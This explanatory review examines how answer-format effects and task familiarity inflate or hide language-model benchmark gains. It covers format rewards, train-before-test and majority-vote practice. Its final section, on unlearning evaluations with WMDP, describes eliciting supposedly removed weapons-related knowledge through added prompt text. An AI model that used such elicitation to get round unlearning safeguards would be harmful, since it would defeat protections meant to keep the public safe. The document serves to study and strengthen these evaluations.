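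Lyu doesn't estimate how much of any published gain is format gain. For one of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pairs, SimpleRL's developers report that MMLU accuracy rose by 18.6 points. On Lyu's outputs with the prompt that asks for a box, accuracy rises by 31.8 points with the box-only extractor and 3.8 with the fixed one, but falls by 12.2 with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. The developers used different prompts and sampling settings from Lyu's, so separating the format gain from the rest of their 18.6 points would require the outputs they scored.

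### Rewarding only the format

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward just for putting an answer in a box, whether or not the answer was correct. The first version of the paper reports that this raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers.

The gain from the format reward doesn't show that about half of the normal gain is format. Shao and colleagues also tried a completely random reward, and it raised accuracy by 21.4 points, more than the format reward did. A random reward doesn't favour boxed answers, so something besides format must have improved.

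Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping biases the updates towards what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in computer code without running it. Training with rewards unrelated to correctness raised the share of replies that did so from 65% to more than 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which tend to answer differently.

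Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to complete mathematics questions given only the beginning. Qwen2.5 was good at reconstructing questions from older benchmarks, while Llama 3 was not. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) warns that contaminated training data can make reinforcement learning results unreliable. Memorised answers could help explain why almost any reward seems to work on Qwen models.

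In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a format reward on a wider range of models. Their program also checked that the answer was a valid mathematical expression. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 63.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
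| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 76.2 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 31.0 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.0 | 27.4 | 22.4 |
| Mathstral-7B (based on Mistral) | 51.4 | 52.0 | 61.8 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward produced 92% as much gain as the correctness reward, compared with 47% in Shao and colleagues' experiment on the same model and test. The stricter format check may partly explain the difference, since a model has to finish its reply with a usable answer to pass it. The two rewards had nearly the same effect for about the first 15 training steps, after which the model trained with the format reward barely improved.

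DeepSeek-Math's starting score of 1.0% is suspiciously low for a model built for mathematics. Xin and colleagues used a prompt designed for Qwen models throughout, so part of DeepSeek-Math's gain may come from adapting to an unfamiliar prompt.

Mathstral gained almost nothing on this test from the format reward, but it reached 62.8% when Xin and colleagues also rewarded replies of moderate length. The combined reward worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, even though it contained no information about which answers were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.8% with the combined reward, with or without clipping. The combined reward also produced considerable gains on tests published after the Qwen2.5 models, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

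A format reward contains no answers, so it can't teach a model new mathematical facts. But it can lead the model to write fewer endless or cut-off solutions and so reach more correct answers. The gain from a format reward can therefore include more than Lyu's format gain, which counts only improvement that disappears when the scorer accepts answers in any clear form.

### What improved in training on one problem

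In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model could already do most of the working, and the training data gave the answer as 12.8 instead of about 12.7. Even so, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. Rewarding the model only for giving an answer the grader could read, whether or not it was correct, raised accuracy to 65.4%.

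The share of replies with a box rose at the same time, which could mean that the model had simply started putting its answers in boxes. To check, Wang and colleagues had a language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each reply contained the correct answer, boxed or not. The table shows results over one training run.

| Training step | Replies with a box (%) | Accuracy, usual program (%) | Accuracy, model judge (%) |
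|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| 1,300 | 96.6 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

Scores rose 38.0 points with the usual program and 38.8 with the judge, so practically none of the gain was format gain in Lyu's sense. Before training, the judge didn't find many correct answers outside the answer box that the program had missed. The program came from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code, which can also read answers in the text, so it would have counted most of them.

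A more likely explanation is that the untrained model often failed to finish. About 40% of its MATH-500 replies ended in repeated text, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on one problem may have taught the model to stop and give an answer, making an ability it already had more reliable.

Accuracy also kept rising after the share of boxed replies had levelled off. Between steps 60 and 1,860, it rose by 4.2 points as scored by the usual program and 4.0 as scored by the judge, while the share of boxed replies fell slightly. This is a net gain of about 20 correct answers on 500 questions in one run, so it is only moderate evidence of better problem solving.

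As further evidence, the model scored 7.4 points higher with the correctness reward than with the format reward, although it used the box about equally often after both. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its last step, the cube root of 2,048, accuracy reached only 65.4%, the same as with the format reward. Working through the whole problem apparently taught the model something beyond how to give a final answer. Chance may have affected the size of both gaps, because the researchers used the test scores to pick the best saved version from each run.

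### Formatting first, more correct answers later

Du and colleagues scored the same outputs in both strict and lenient form throughout training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the results in per cent were:

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Replies in the required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| After long training | 40.8 | 40.8 | 98.3 |

Strict accuracy rose by 35.8 points and lenient accuracy by 10.8, so about 70% of the strict gain came from answer format. In an earlier, shorter run, lenient accuracy had hardly changed. Du and colleagues found a similar split when they tested the model on MATH-500 after training on GSM8K. Strict accuracy rose by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3.

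The rise in lenient accuracy is evidence of more correct answers, but not strong evidence. The percentages fit a test of 120 questions, and the error ranges the paper gives for similar results imply the same number. The rise would then be 13 more correct answers, which would fall just short of statistical significance in a simple test that treats the two sets of replies as independent.

Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into many separate features. Training mainly strengthened features linked to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, new reasoning steps and the marks around mathematical text. About 86% of this strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

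The researchers artificially strengthened these features in the untrained model to test whether they affected the output. The share of replies in the required form rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, slightly above the level after the shorter training run. Lenient accuracy rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, which could be due to chance. The features evidently control how the model presents its work, but this experiment gives little sign that they also improve its mathematics.

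Xiaomi's LLM-Core Team noticed the same early effect in its MiMo model. In a 2025 report cited by Lyu, the team observed that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly adapted the model to the answer extractor.

### Base models that started too low

A trained model can also seem to improve because the researchers underestimated the base model. In the 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including those by Shao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. In most of them, the score reported for the base model was well below the figure in Qwen's reports or in standardised evaluations. Some trained models scored lower than a properly tested base model.

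Chandak and colleagues list unsuitable prompts, faulty answer extraction, wrong sampling settings and overly short length limits among the likely causes. Some of these problems can make the base model lose track of the question or reach the length limit before it answers, so rescoring its stored replies with a better extractor wouldn't fully correct its score. The evaluator would have to run the base model again.

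A model's starting score can be understated by as much as the gain being measured. According to Graphcore's summary of *Spurious Rewards*, critics put Qwen2.5-Math-7B's true starting score on MATH-500 at 64.3%, not 49.4%. Adding the 13.8 points from the format reward to the lower figure gives 63.2%, which is no better than the corrected starting score. The 78.5% reached with the correctness reward would still be about 14 points above the corrected score.

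Comparing the trained model with a corrected baseline isn't always fair, because some of Qwen's official scores come from prompts with solved examples, while many trained models answered without any. Chandak and colleagues accept this but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than adding a few solved examples to the prompt does.

Wang and colleagues made that comparison. When they put the sail problem and a solution written by the model in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4% with no training. Training on the same problem raised it to 79.2%. The gain from the prompt alone was thus 87% of the gain from training for this model, but only 63% for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Qwen's four official examples raised the larger model's score only to 59.2%, so the choice of example mattered a lot.

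According to Lyu's summary, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A sober look at progress in language model reasoning* that results on reasoning tests depend heavily on how evaluators run them, and warned that formatting can create false gains. Chandak and colleagues took some of the standardised scores they used from this paper.

### When a gain counts as a new ability

If the trained model gets a higher lenient score than a properly tested base model, training has made correct answers more frequent, but the base model may already have been able to produce them. Researchers often test whether it could with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

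Du and colleagues selected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the untrained model repeatedly, 23.5% of single attempts were correct, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. For these problems, training made an existing ability more reliable. But they are school-level problems with whole-number answers, so some of the correct attempts may have come from lucky guesses or faulty reasoning.

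Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can do more than this. According to Lyu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models do better with few attempts but base models do better with many, and concluded that current methods don't create fundamentally new reasoning patterns. Du and colleagues cite opposing work, including a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, which reports that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Most experiments on format used small models and short training runs, so they are weak evidence about what longer training can achieve.

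Answer format can distort this test too. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts but puts only one in ten of those correct answers in the required form. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^64 ≈ 96%

with lenient scoring, but only

1 − (1 − 0.005)^64 ≈ 27%

with strict scoring. A strict scorer would usually conclude that the base model couldn't solve the problem at all. If training then taught the model only to use the required form, the problem would look like a new ability.

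## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Models differ in task familiarity, meaning how much they have been trained on a test's type of question and answer form, and this can make one model look more capable than another. A lenient extractor can find an answer in an unexpected place, but it can't make up for a lack of practice. Some researchers therefore give every model the same practice before testing it, a procedure called train-before-test.

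### Practice without leaked questions

A model can gain task familiarity without seeing any of the test's questions. Training on thousands of other lettered questions, for example, teaches it to compare the options and reply with a letter. This is different from contamination, in which the test's own questions end up in the training data and the model may memorise their answers. Writing new test questions makes memorised answers useless, but a model still benefits from practice on similar questions.

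*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how developers use knowledge of a test's tasks during training. Some mix instructions and answers into a base model's pretraining text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Organisers afterwards let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

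### Older and newer models after the same practice

To measure the effect, the researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such training around then. Moving the cutoff by two months either way gave similar results.

Newer models might do better simply because developers spent more computing power on them. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as

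*C* ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7 × 10²³ operations. They then fitted the formula

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *new*

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *c* is the point at which models start to beat chance, and *α* is the gain from further compute. The variable *new* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

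Next they fine-tuned every model on the same data. The multiple-choice data consisted of about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and the mathematics data consisted of about 600,000 problems from two public collections. The table shows the difference between newer and older models in percentage points. In the last column, the figures for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag come from models fine-tuned on the multiple-choice data.

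| Test | Difference before practice | Difference after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, lettered | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |

Only the first four differences before practice are statistically significant, and all four favour the newer models. After practice, none is.

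The cloze results make contamination an unlikely explanation for the newer models' lead. If these models had memorised the questions, they should have led in cloze form too. They lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag only when the options have letters, which suggests that they are better at lettered questions. The results don't prove that newer and older models know equally much, because the cloze form can hide real differences between strong models.

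Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also re-created the lead using only older models. After one round of practice, copies of these models scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice reduced the differences to 0.6 points. Practice alone can therefore produce a lead of the size seen in newer models.

The adjustment worked less well on some harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4, possibly because the practice questions mostly had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead after practice was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

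Practice also changed which models looked best. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved by 16. Before practice, the Qwen 1.5 family was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU. After practice, scores in all three families rose with compute in much the same way.

A newer model can be noticeably better for users even if it performs no better than an older model trained with the same compute. Llama 3 8B took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B and performs about as well, but it is much cheaper to run because it is smaller.

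### What happens to sudden jumps

On MMLU, models score near chance up to a certain amount of training compute and then improve quickly. For the older models, 64,000 practice questions lowered this threshold by a factor of 23, from about 1.3 × 10²² operations (roughly the compute of Pythia-6.9B) to about 5.6 × 10²⁰ (close to that of Pythia-410M). A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% after.

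Schaeffer and colleagues had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. That explanation fits long arithmetic answers, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp rise on MMLU with lettered answers when they used the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the model's probabilities. For lettered questions, much of the jump seems to come from learning to use the letters.

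### Rankings that agree across tests

If unequal practice distorts scores, equal practice should make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

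Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over pairs of benchmarks, it rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered a pair of models the same way 76% of the time before practice and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

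Much of this agreement comes from large models beating small ones on every test. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average agreement was only 0.19 before practice and 0.28 after. Someone choosing between models of that size still can't rely on results from one benchmark to predict results on another.

Higher agreement doesn't always mean better measurement, either, since tests of different abilities should agree less. Before practice, the language understanding tests had an average agreement of 0.54 with each other and 0.37 with the question-answering tests. After practice, the figures were 0.75 and 0.76, so the gap had disappeared. Zhang and colleagues believe that practice removes artificial differences and reveals one underlying factor, which rises with pretraining compute. But thousands of practice questions may also even out real strengths and weaknesses.

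### Practising on the test questions without their answers

Train-before-test needs suitable practice data, and the choice of data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four public collections. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Some benchmarks, such as the AIME mathematics competition, have no official practice set.

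Their alternative uses the test questions themselves, with almost no answers:

1. Pick one question with a known answer. For MATH-500, they chose it at random from the easiest level.
2. Train the model on this question with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described in the previous section, using 32 replies at a time.
3. Move on to the test questions, without their answers. The model writes 32 replies to each question, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct.
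4. Reward the replies that give this majority answer, and repeat for 300 steps with four questions per step.
5. Have the trained model answer the test questions again, and mark the new replies with the real answer key.

The choice of labelled question hardly affected the result. Accuracy on MATH-500 varied by less than one point across three random choices. The method was also faster than fine-tuning on a large practice set. For a small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, while fine-tuning took about 32 times as long.

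### A 27-point gap that nearly disappears

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had trained to reason better. In published results, the trained versions averaged 27.07 points higher than the base model. After all the models had the same practice, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the trained versions. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task more than better reasoning. Lyu reached a similar conclusion about some gains by changing only the answer extractor.

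DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead after practice, which shows that the method doesn't make all models equal. Its developers had trained it on solutions written by a much stronger model, which may have taught it something that the short practice couldn't.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the scores before practice come from earlier papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice themselves, under one set of conditions. Chandak and colleagues found that papers on reinforcement learning often report base-model scores that are too low. Simply testing all the models in the same way might therefore have removed part of the 27 points.

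In a smaller comparison with a Llama model, the published MATH-500 scores were 0.6% for the base model and 50.0% for its trained version. After practice, they were 40.5% and 46.3%. The base model probably scored so low at first because it wasn't giving readable answers. The trained version's score fell, possibly because the testing conditions had changed. If Wang and Heckel had measured the scores before practice themselves, with a lenient extractor, we could tell how much of the change came from practice.

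### Practice on a medical test

The method is most useful where practice data is expensive. MIMIC-CDM, a test of clinical decisions, has no training set, and doctors would have to write one. In the version Wang and Heckel used, the model receives a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and chooses among four diagnoses. In the first stage, they used one labelled case for each diagnosis.

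Practice raised Gemma-3-1B's accuracy from 21.9% to 42.3% and MedGemma-3-4B's from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached about the same accuracy as doctors in an earlier study. This result doesn't extend to ordinary clinical work, where a doctor has to decide which examinations to order and isn't limited to four diagnoses.

Some of the improvement may come from better compliance with the answer format. The marking program accepted only the exact name of the diagnosis inside a box, and Gemma-3-1B started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to answer in that form. Rescoring the original replies leniently would show how many correct diagnoses the program had marked wrong.

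The labelled cases were essential for at least one model. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained by majority voting without them, it ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies and scored 25.0%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when a wrong answer is the most common one, the model is rewarded for giving it, which makes it more common in the next round.

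### Does practice reveal an ability or teach it?

One objection to train-before-test is that practice may teach the ability the test is supposed to measure. If the control group in a drug trial is later given the drug and becomes as healthy as the treatment group, the drug may well have worked. Likewise, a base model that catches up after practice may have just learned what the other models had already learned, so equal scores don't show that it had the ability from the start.

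How serious this is depends on the test. The practice questions for MMLU are largely reading comprehension, according to Wang and Heckel, so they probably teach few facts about MMLU's 57 subjects. The newer models also had no significant lead on MMLU in cloze form, even though the older models had had no practice there. Both findings suggest that most of the 7.3-point lead came from familiarity with lettered questions. The case is weaker for GSM8K, because 600,000 mathematics problems can easily teach a model some mathematics.

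Majority voting can also do more than teach a format, even though it uses no correct answers. Suppose a model has to answer two kinds of question:

- On three quarters of the questions, it gives the right answer in 40% of its replies, and no wrong answer appears in more than 20%.
- On the other quarter, it gives the right answer in 20% of its replies and the same wrong answer in 40%.

The model's average accuracy is 35%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, its accuracy rises to 75%. The model has learned no new facts, but it more reliably gives the answers it already favoured. It may have used the required format throughout, in which case a lenient extractor would report the same 40-point gain.

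An evaluator can take the majority answer from the untrained model's replies to look for this effect without training. In the example, the majority answer would also score 75%. With a limited number of replies, the majority will sometimes differ from the answer the model is most likely to give. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from cases where the most likely answer is wrong. Collecting more replies reduces only the sampling error.

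*TTRL* (2025), which introduced majority-vote training on test questions, reports that trained models can score higher than the majority vote they learned from, and that they come close to models trained on the real test answers. Learning where to put an answer can't easily explain these scores, so the models probably also became better at solving the problems.

There is some evidence that the models already differed before practice. Zhang and colleagues measured how well base models predicted recent text from Wikipedia and two other sites before any fine-tuning. Rankings by this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice (average tau of 0.78). However, a model that predicts text well may also learn faster from practice, so the agreement doesn't show that it already had the tested skill. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by saying their scores measure a model's "potential",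 meaning what it can achieve after adaptation.

Practice can also reveal what a model already knows and teach it something new at the same time. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned to match medical terms with their identifier codes. It reached 100% accuracy on terms it already had some hidden knowledge of, and did less well on the others. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for separating the two effects, but evaluators don't yet have a standard way to do so.

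### What the split-half check rules out

Wang and Heckel checked whether models overfit to test questions when they practise on them. They split MATH-500 into two random halves of 250 questions, trained models on one half and tested them on both. Accuracy was nearly the same on the two halves.

This makes it unlikely that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from memorising answers to particular questions. The models may still have learned mathematics, because anything useful they learned from one half would also help with the other.

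The check also covers only part of the study. It used models with at most 3 billion parameters and a learning rate one fifth of that in the main experiment. It did not cover AIME, where memorisation is a greater risk. The models practised on only 60 AIME questions, four per step for 300 steps, so they saw each one about 20 times, compared with two or three times in the main MATH-500 experiment.

### Solved examples as a lighter form of practice

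Putting solved examples in the prompt takes far less compute than training and doesn't change the model, so it is less likely to teach a new ability. But it also corrects less of the difference in familiarity. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, five examples raised the average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.76. The newer models' leads of 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K were measured with five examples already in the prompt.

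### Training on several forms of each question

Another approach is to train a model on many question forms so that its score depends less on which one the test uses. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They wrote three versions of each form, and a model had to get at least two right to pass. No question appeared in both the training and test sets.

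The table shows GLM4-9B's results in per cent. The training runs in the two middle rows used the same number of examples, while the run in the last row used about twice as many.

| Training | Passed in at least one form | Passed in all four | Lettered questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 47.7 | 26.6 |
| Lettered questions only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 26.6 |
| A random 30% of questions in all four forms | 90.4 | 17.0 | 51.6 | 30.7 |
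| Every question in all four forms | 92.2 | 19.6 | 52.7 | 34.2 |

Practice with lettered questions raised the lettered score by 5.5 points but did not improve the score on open questions. An evaluator who gave models only this practice would see an improvement that doesn't carry over to other forms. Mixed practice improved both scores, although even the best version of the model passed all four forms of fewer than one in five questions. A larger model, GLM4-32B, passed all four forms of 26.0% of questions without this training and 31.1% with it.

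Guessing has a large effect on the measure in the first column, so its rise from 76.7% to 92.2% may not reflect new knowledge. With four options and independent guesses, a model that knew nothing would pass about 58% of the questions in either lettered or true-or-false form. The rise on open questions is harder to explain by guessing. Since the test questions were new, the model probably got better at using what it knew, although related training questions may have taught it some facts. On an outside set of reasoning tasks, accuracy on open questions rose by only 1.2 points.

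Liu and colleagues didn't test whether this training makes model rankings agree more, so it isn't yet an established substitute for train-before-test.

### Which score answers the question

A developer who plans to fine-tune a model needs its score after practice, because the model that scores best before training may not score best afterward. Researchers comparing pretraining methods also need this score, as does anyone who wants to know what an open model could do after other people train it further. The practice should resemble the training the model will receive.

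People who will use a model without training it further need its score without practice. A hospital that can't retrain a model gains little from knowing that the model would make better diagnoses after 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The score without practice should still come from a suitable prompt and a fair answer extractor, since the hospital can choose both. For many commercial models, it is also the only score available, because their providers don't easily allow fine-tuning.

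To tell whether a training method improved reasoning, researchers need scores from before and after practice for both the base model and the trained one. If the trained model leads before practice but not after it, practice can provide whatever the method did. The method may still be valuable to users, who would otherwise have to supply the practice themselves. If the lead remains, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, familiarity with the task is less likely to explain it.

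## Telling missing knowledge from a lost answer format

Some safety work aims for low evaluation scores. A developer may want a model to lack knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, especially if it plans to publish the model's weights, because users can then undo the model's refusal training. The developer can filter the relevant texts out of the training data or remove the knowledge from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Either way, someone then has to test whether the knowledge is absent.

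The usual test of whether a capability has been removed is WMDP, a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but less dangerous in itself. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly tested removal with multiple-choice questions rather than open-ended ones.

Format problems are more serious when a low score is taken as evidence that a model is safe. A model that knows the answers but has stopped responding properly to lettered questions can score 25% on a four-option test, the same as a model that knows nothing. That mistake makes the model look safer than it is, whereas in an ordinary benchmark it would only make the model look weaker. Conversely, a model with no relevant knowledge can score well above 25% if the options give the answers away.

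### What a fall to chance can mean

Two common unlearning methods are negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to assign lower probability to unwanted answers, and representation misdirection (RMU), which disrupts the model's internal state on the unwanted topic. *Leak@k* (2025) tested both by adding a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%.

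A model that had lost the knowledge should choose an "I don't know" option, but so would one that had only learned to decline. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that also read images, excludes refusals from the measurement. It instructs the model to answer with one of four letters, compares only the probabilities of those letters, and places the correct option in each of the four positions in turn.

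The study also records how often the model ranks the correct answer last. A model with no knowledge should do so about a quarter of the time. A model that does so 60% of the time will have very low accuracy, but it must still have information about which answer is correct.

### Two readings of one question

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, define two ways to read a model's answer to the same multiple-choice item:

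- **Most probable letter:** the program shows the question with its lettered options and picks whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token.
- **Most probable answer text:** the program shows the question without the options and picks the answer with the highest log-probability per token, as in cloze scoring.

For "What is the capital of Canada?", the letter reading checks whether the model prefers the letter beside "Ottawa", and the text reading checks whether it prefers the word "Ottawa".

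Letter scores and text scores can lead to opposite conclusions. Further training brought the unlearned models' letter scores on WMDP's biology questions back to about the original level, but their text scores didn't recover in the same way, especially after NPO. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues put specially designed text before each question to bring out removed knowledge. Accuracy was 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when they checked the model's own words.

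The 26.3% is hard to interpret because the paper describes the measure as open-ended generation in the main text but as maximum text generation in a figure caption. If the model was choosing among four texts, 26.3% is about what random guessing would score. If it was writing freely, guessing would score almost nothing, and 26.3% would be evidence of considerable knowledge.

The 53.9% may overestimate what the model still knew, because the added text can supply answers itself. Feng and colleagues showed this by designing such a text with a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had memorised the test. The text raised the letter score of the ordinary model, which had undergone no unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

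They also compared three definitions of success on 100 questions from each WMDP subject. For each question, they searched for a short addition to the prompt that made the model succeed, and counted only additions below a set length. The table compares the unlearned models' success rates on biology with the original model's.

| What counts as success | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter is more probable than the other three letters | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
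| The right letter is more probable than every other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes the text of the right answer | Lower | Higher |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that the model lost the answer format. It still usually ranked the correct letter above the other letters, but it often ranked a token that wasn't an option letter higher still. Accepting only a written letter would therefore have made unlearning appear to remove much more knowledge than comparing the four letters would have.

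By another measure from the same experiment, NPO made answers harder to draw out, although the last row makes it look counterproductive. Feng and colleagues divided the length of each answer by the length of the shortest addition that produced it, so a higher ratio means the answer was easier to draw out. The median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. They recommend reporting results for every format side by side, and acknowledge that they tested only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks.

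### A shortcut-resistant test and a cloze test

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data instead. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with texts on the unwanted biology and some without. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In the last stage of training, their weak filter used a classifier to readmit some of those documents.

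WMDP's 1,273 biology questions were a poor test of the result, because always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two new versions:

- **Robust multiple choice (868 questions):** they showed only the options to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, and removed the 405 questions that all three answered correctly.
- **Verified cloze (1,076 questions):** they had OpenAI's o3 identify questions that make no sense without visible options, removed those 197, and scored the text of each answer with a correction for length.

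The table shows accuracy in per cent. Chance is 25% throughout.

| Model | All questions, lettered | The 405 shortcut questions, lettered | Robust multiple choice | Verified cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

The strongly filtered model scores at chance on the cloze questions, so strong filtering removed all of the unfiltered model's lead over chance there. On the robust questions, it still scores almost 10 points above chance, far more than sampling error could explain, and filtering removed about 47% of the lead. Dropping the shortcut questions lowered every score but hardly changed that proportion, which was 46% on the full lettered test.

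The test format also affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after training and disrupts how a model processes the unwanted topic. Circuit breaking did slightly better on lettered questions, and filtering did slightly better on cloze.

Guessing may explain much of the filtered models' remaining lettered score. The selection rule removed a question only if all three models guessed it, so many questions that one or two could guess remained. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% of the full set right from the options alone, or about 696 questions. Subtracting the 405 removed questions, all of which it guessed, leaves 291 correct out of the remaining 868, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2 32B. The filtered models' 34% to 35% is therefore close to what a model can score without seeing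 the questions. Testing the filtered models with the questions hidden would show how much of their score comes from the options.

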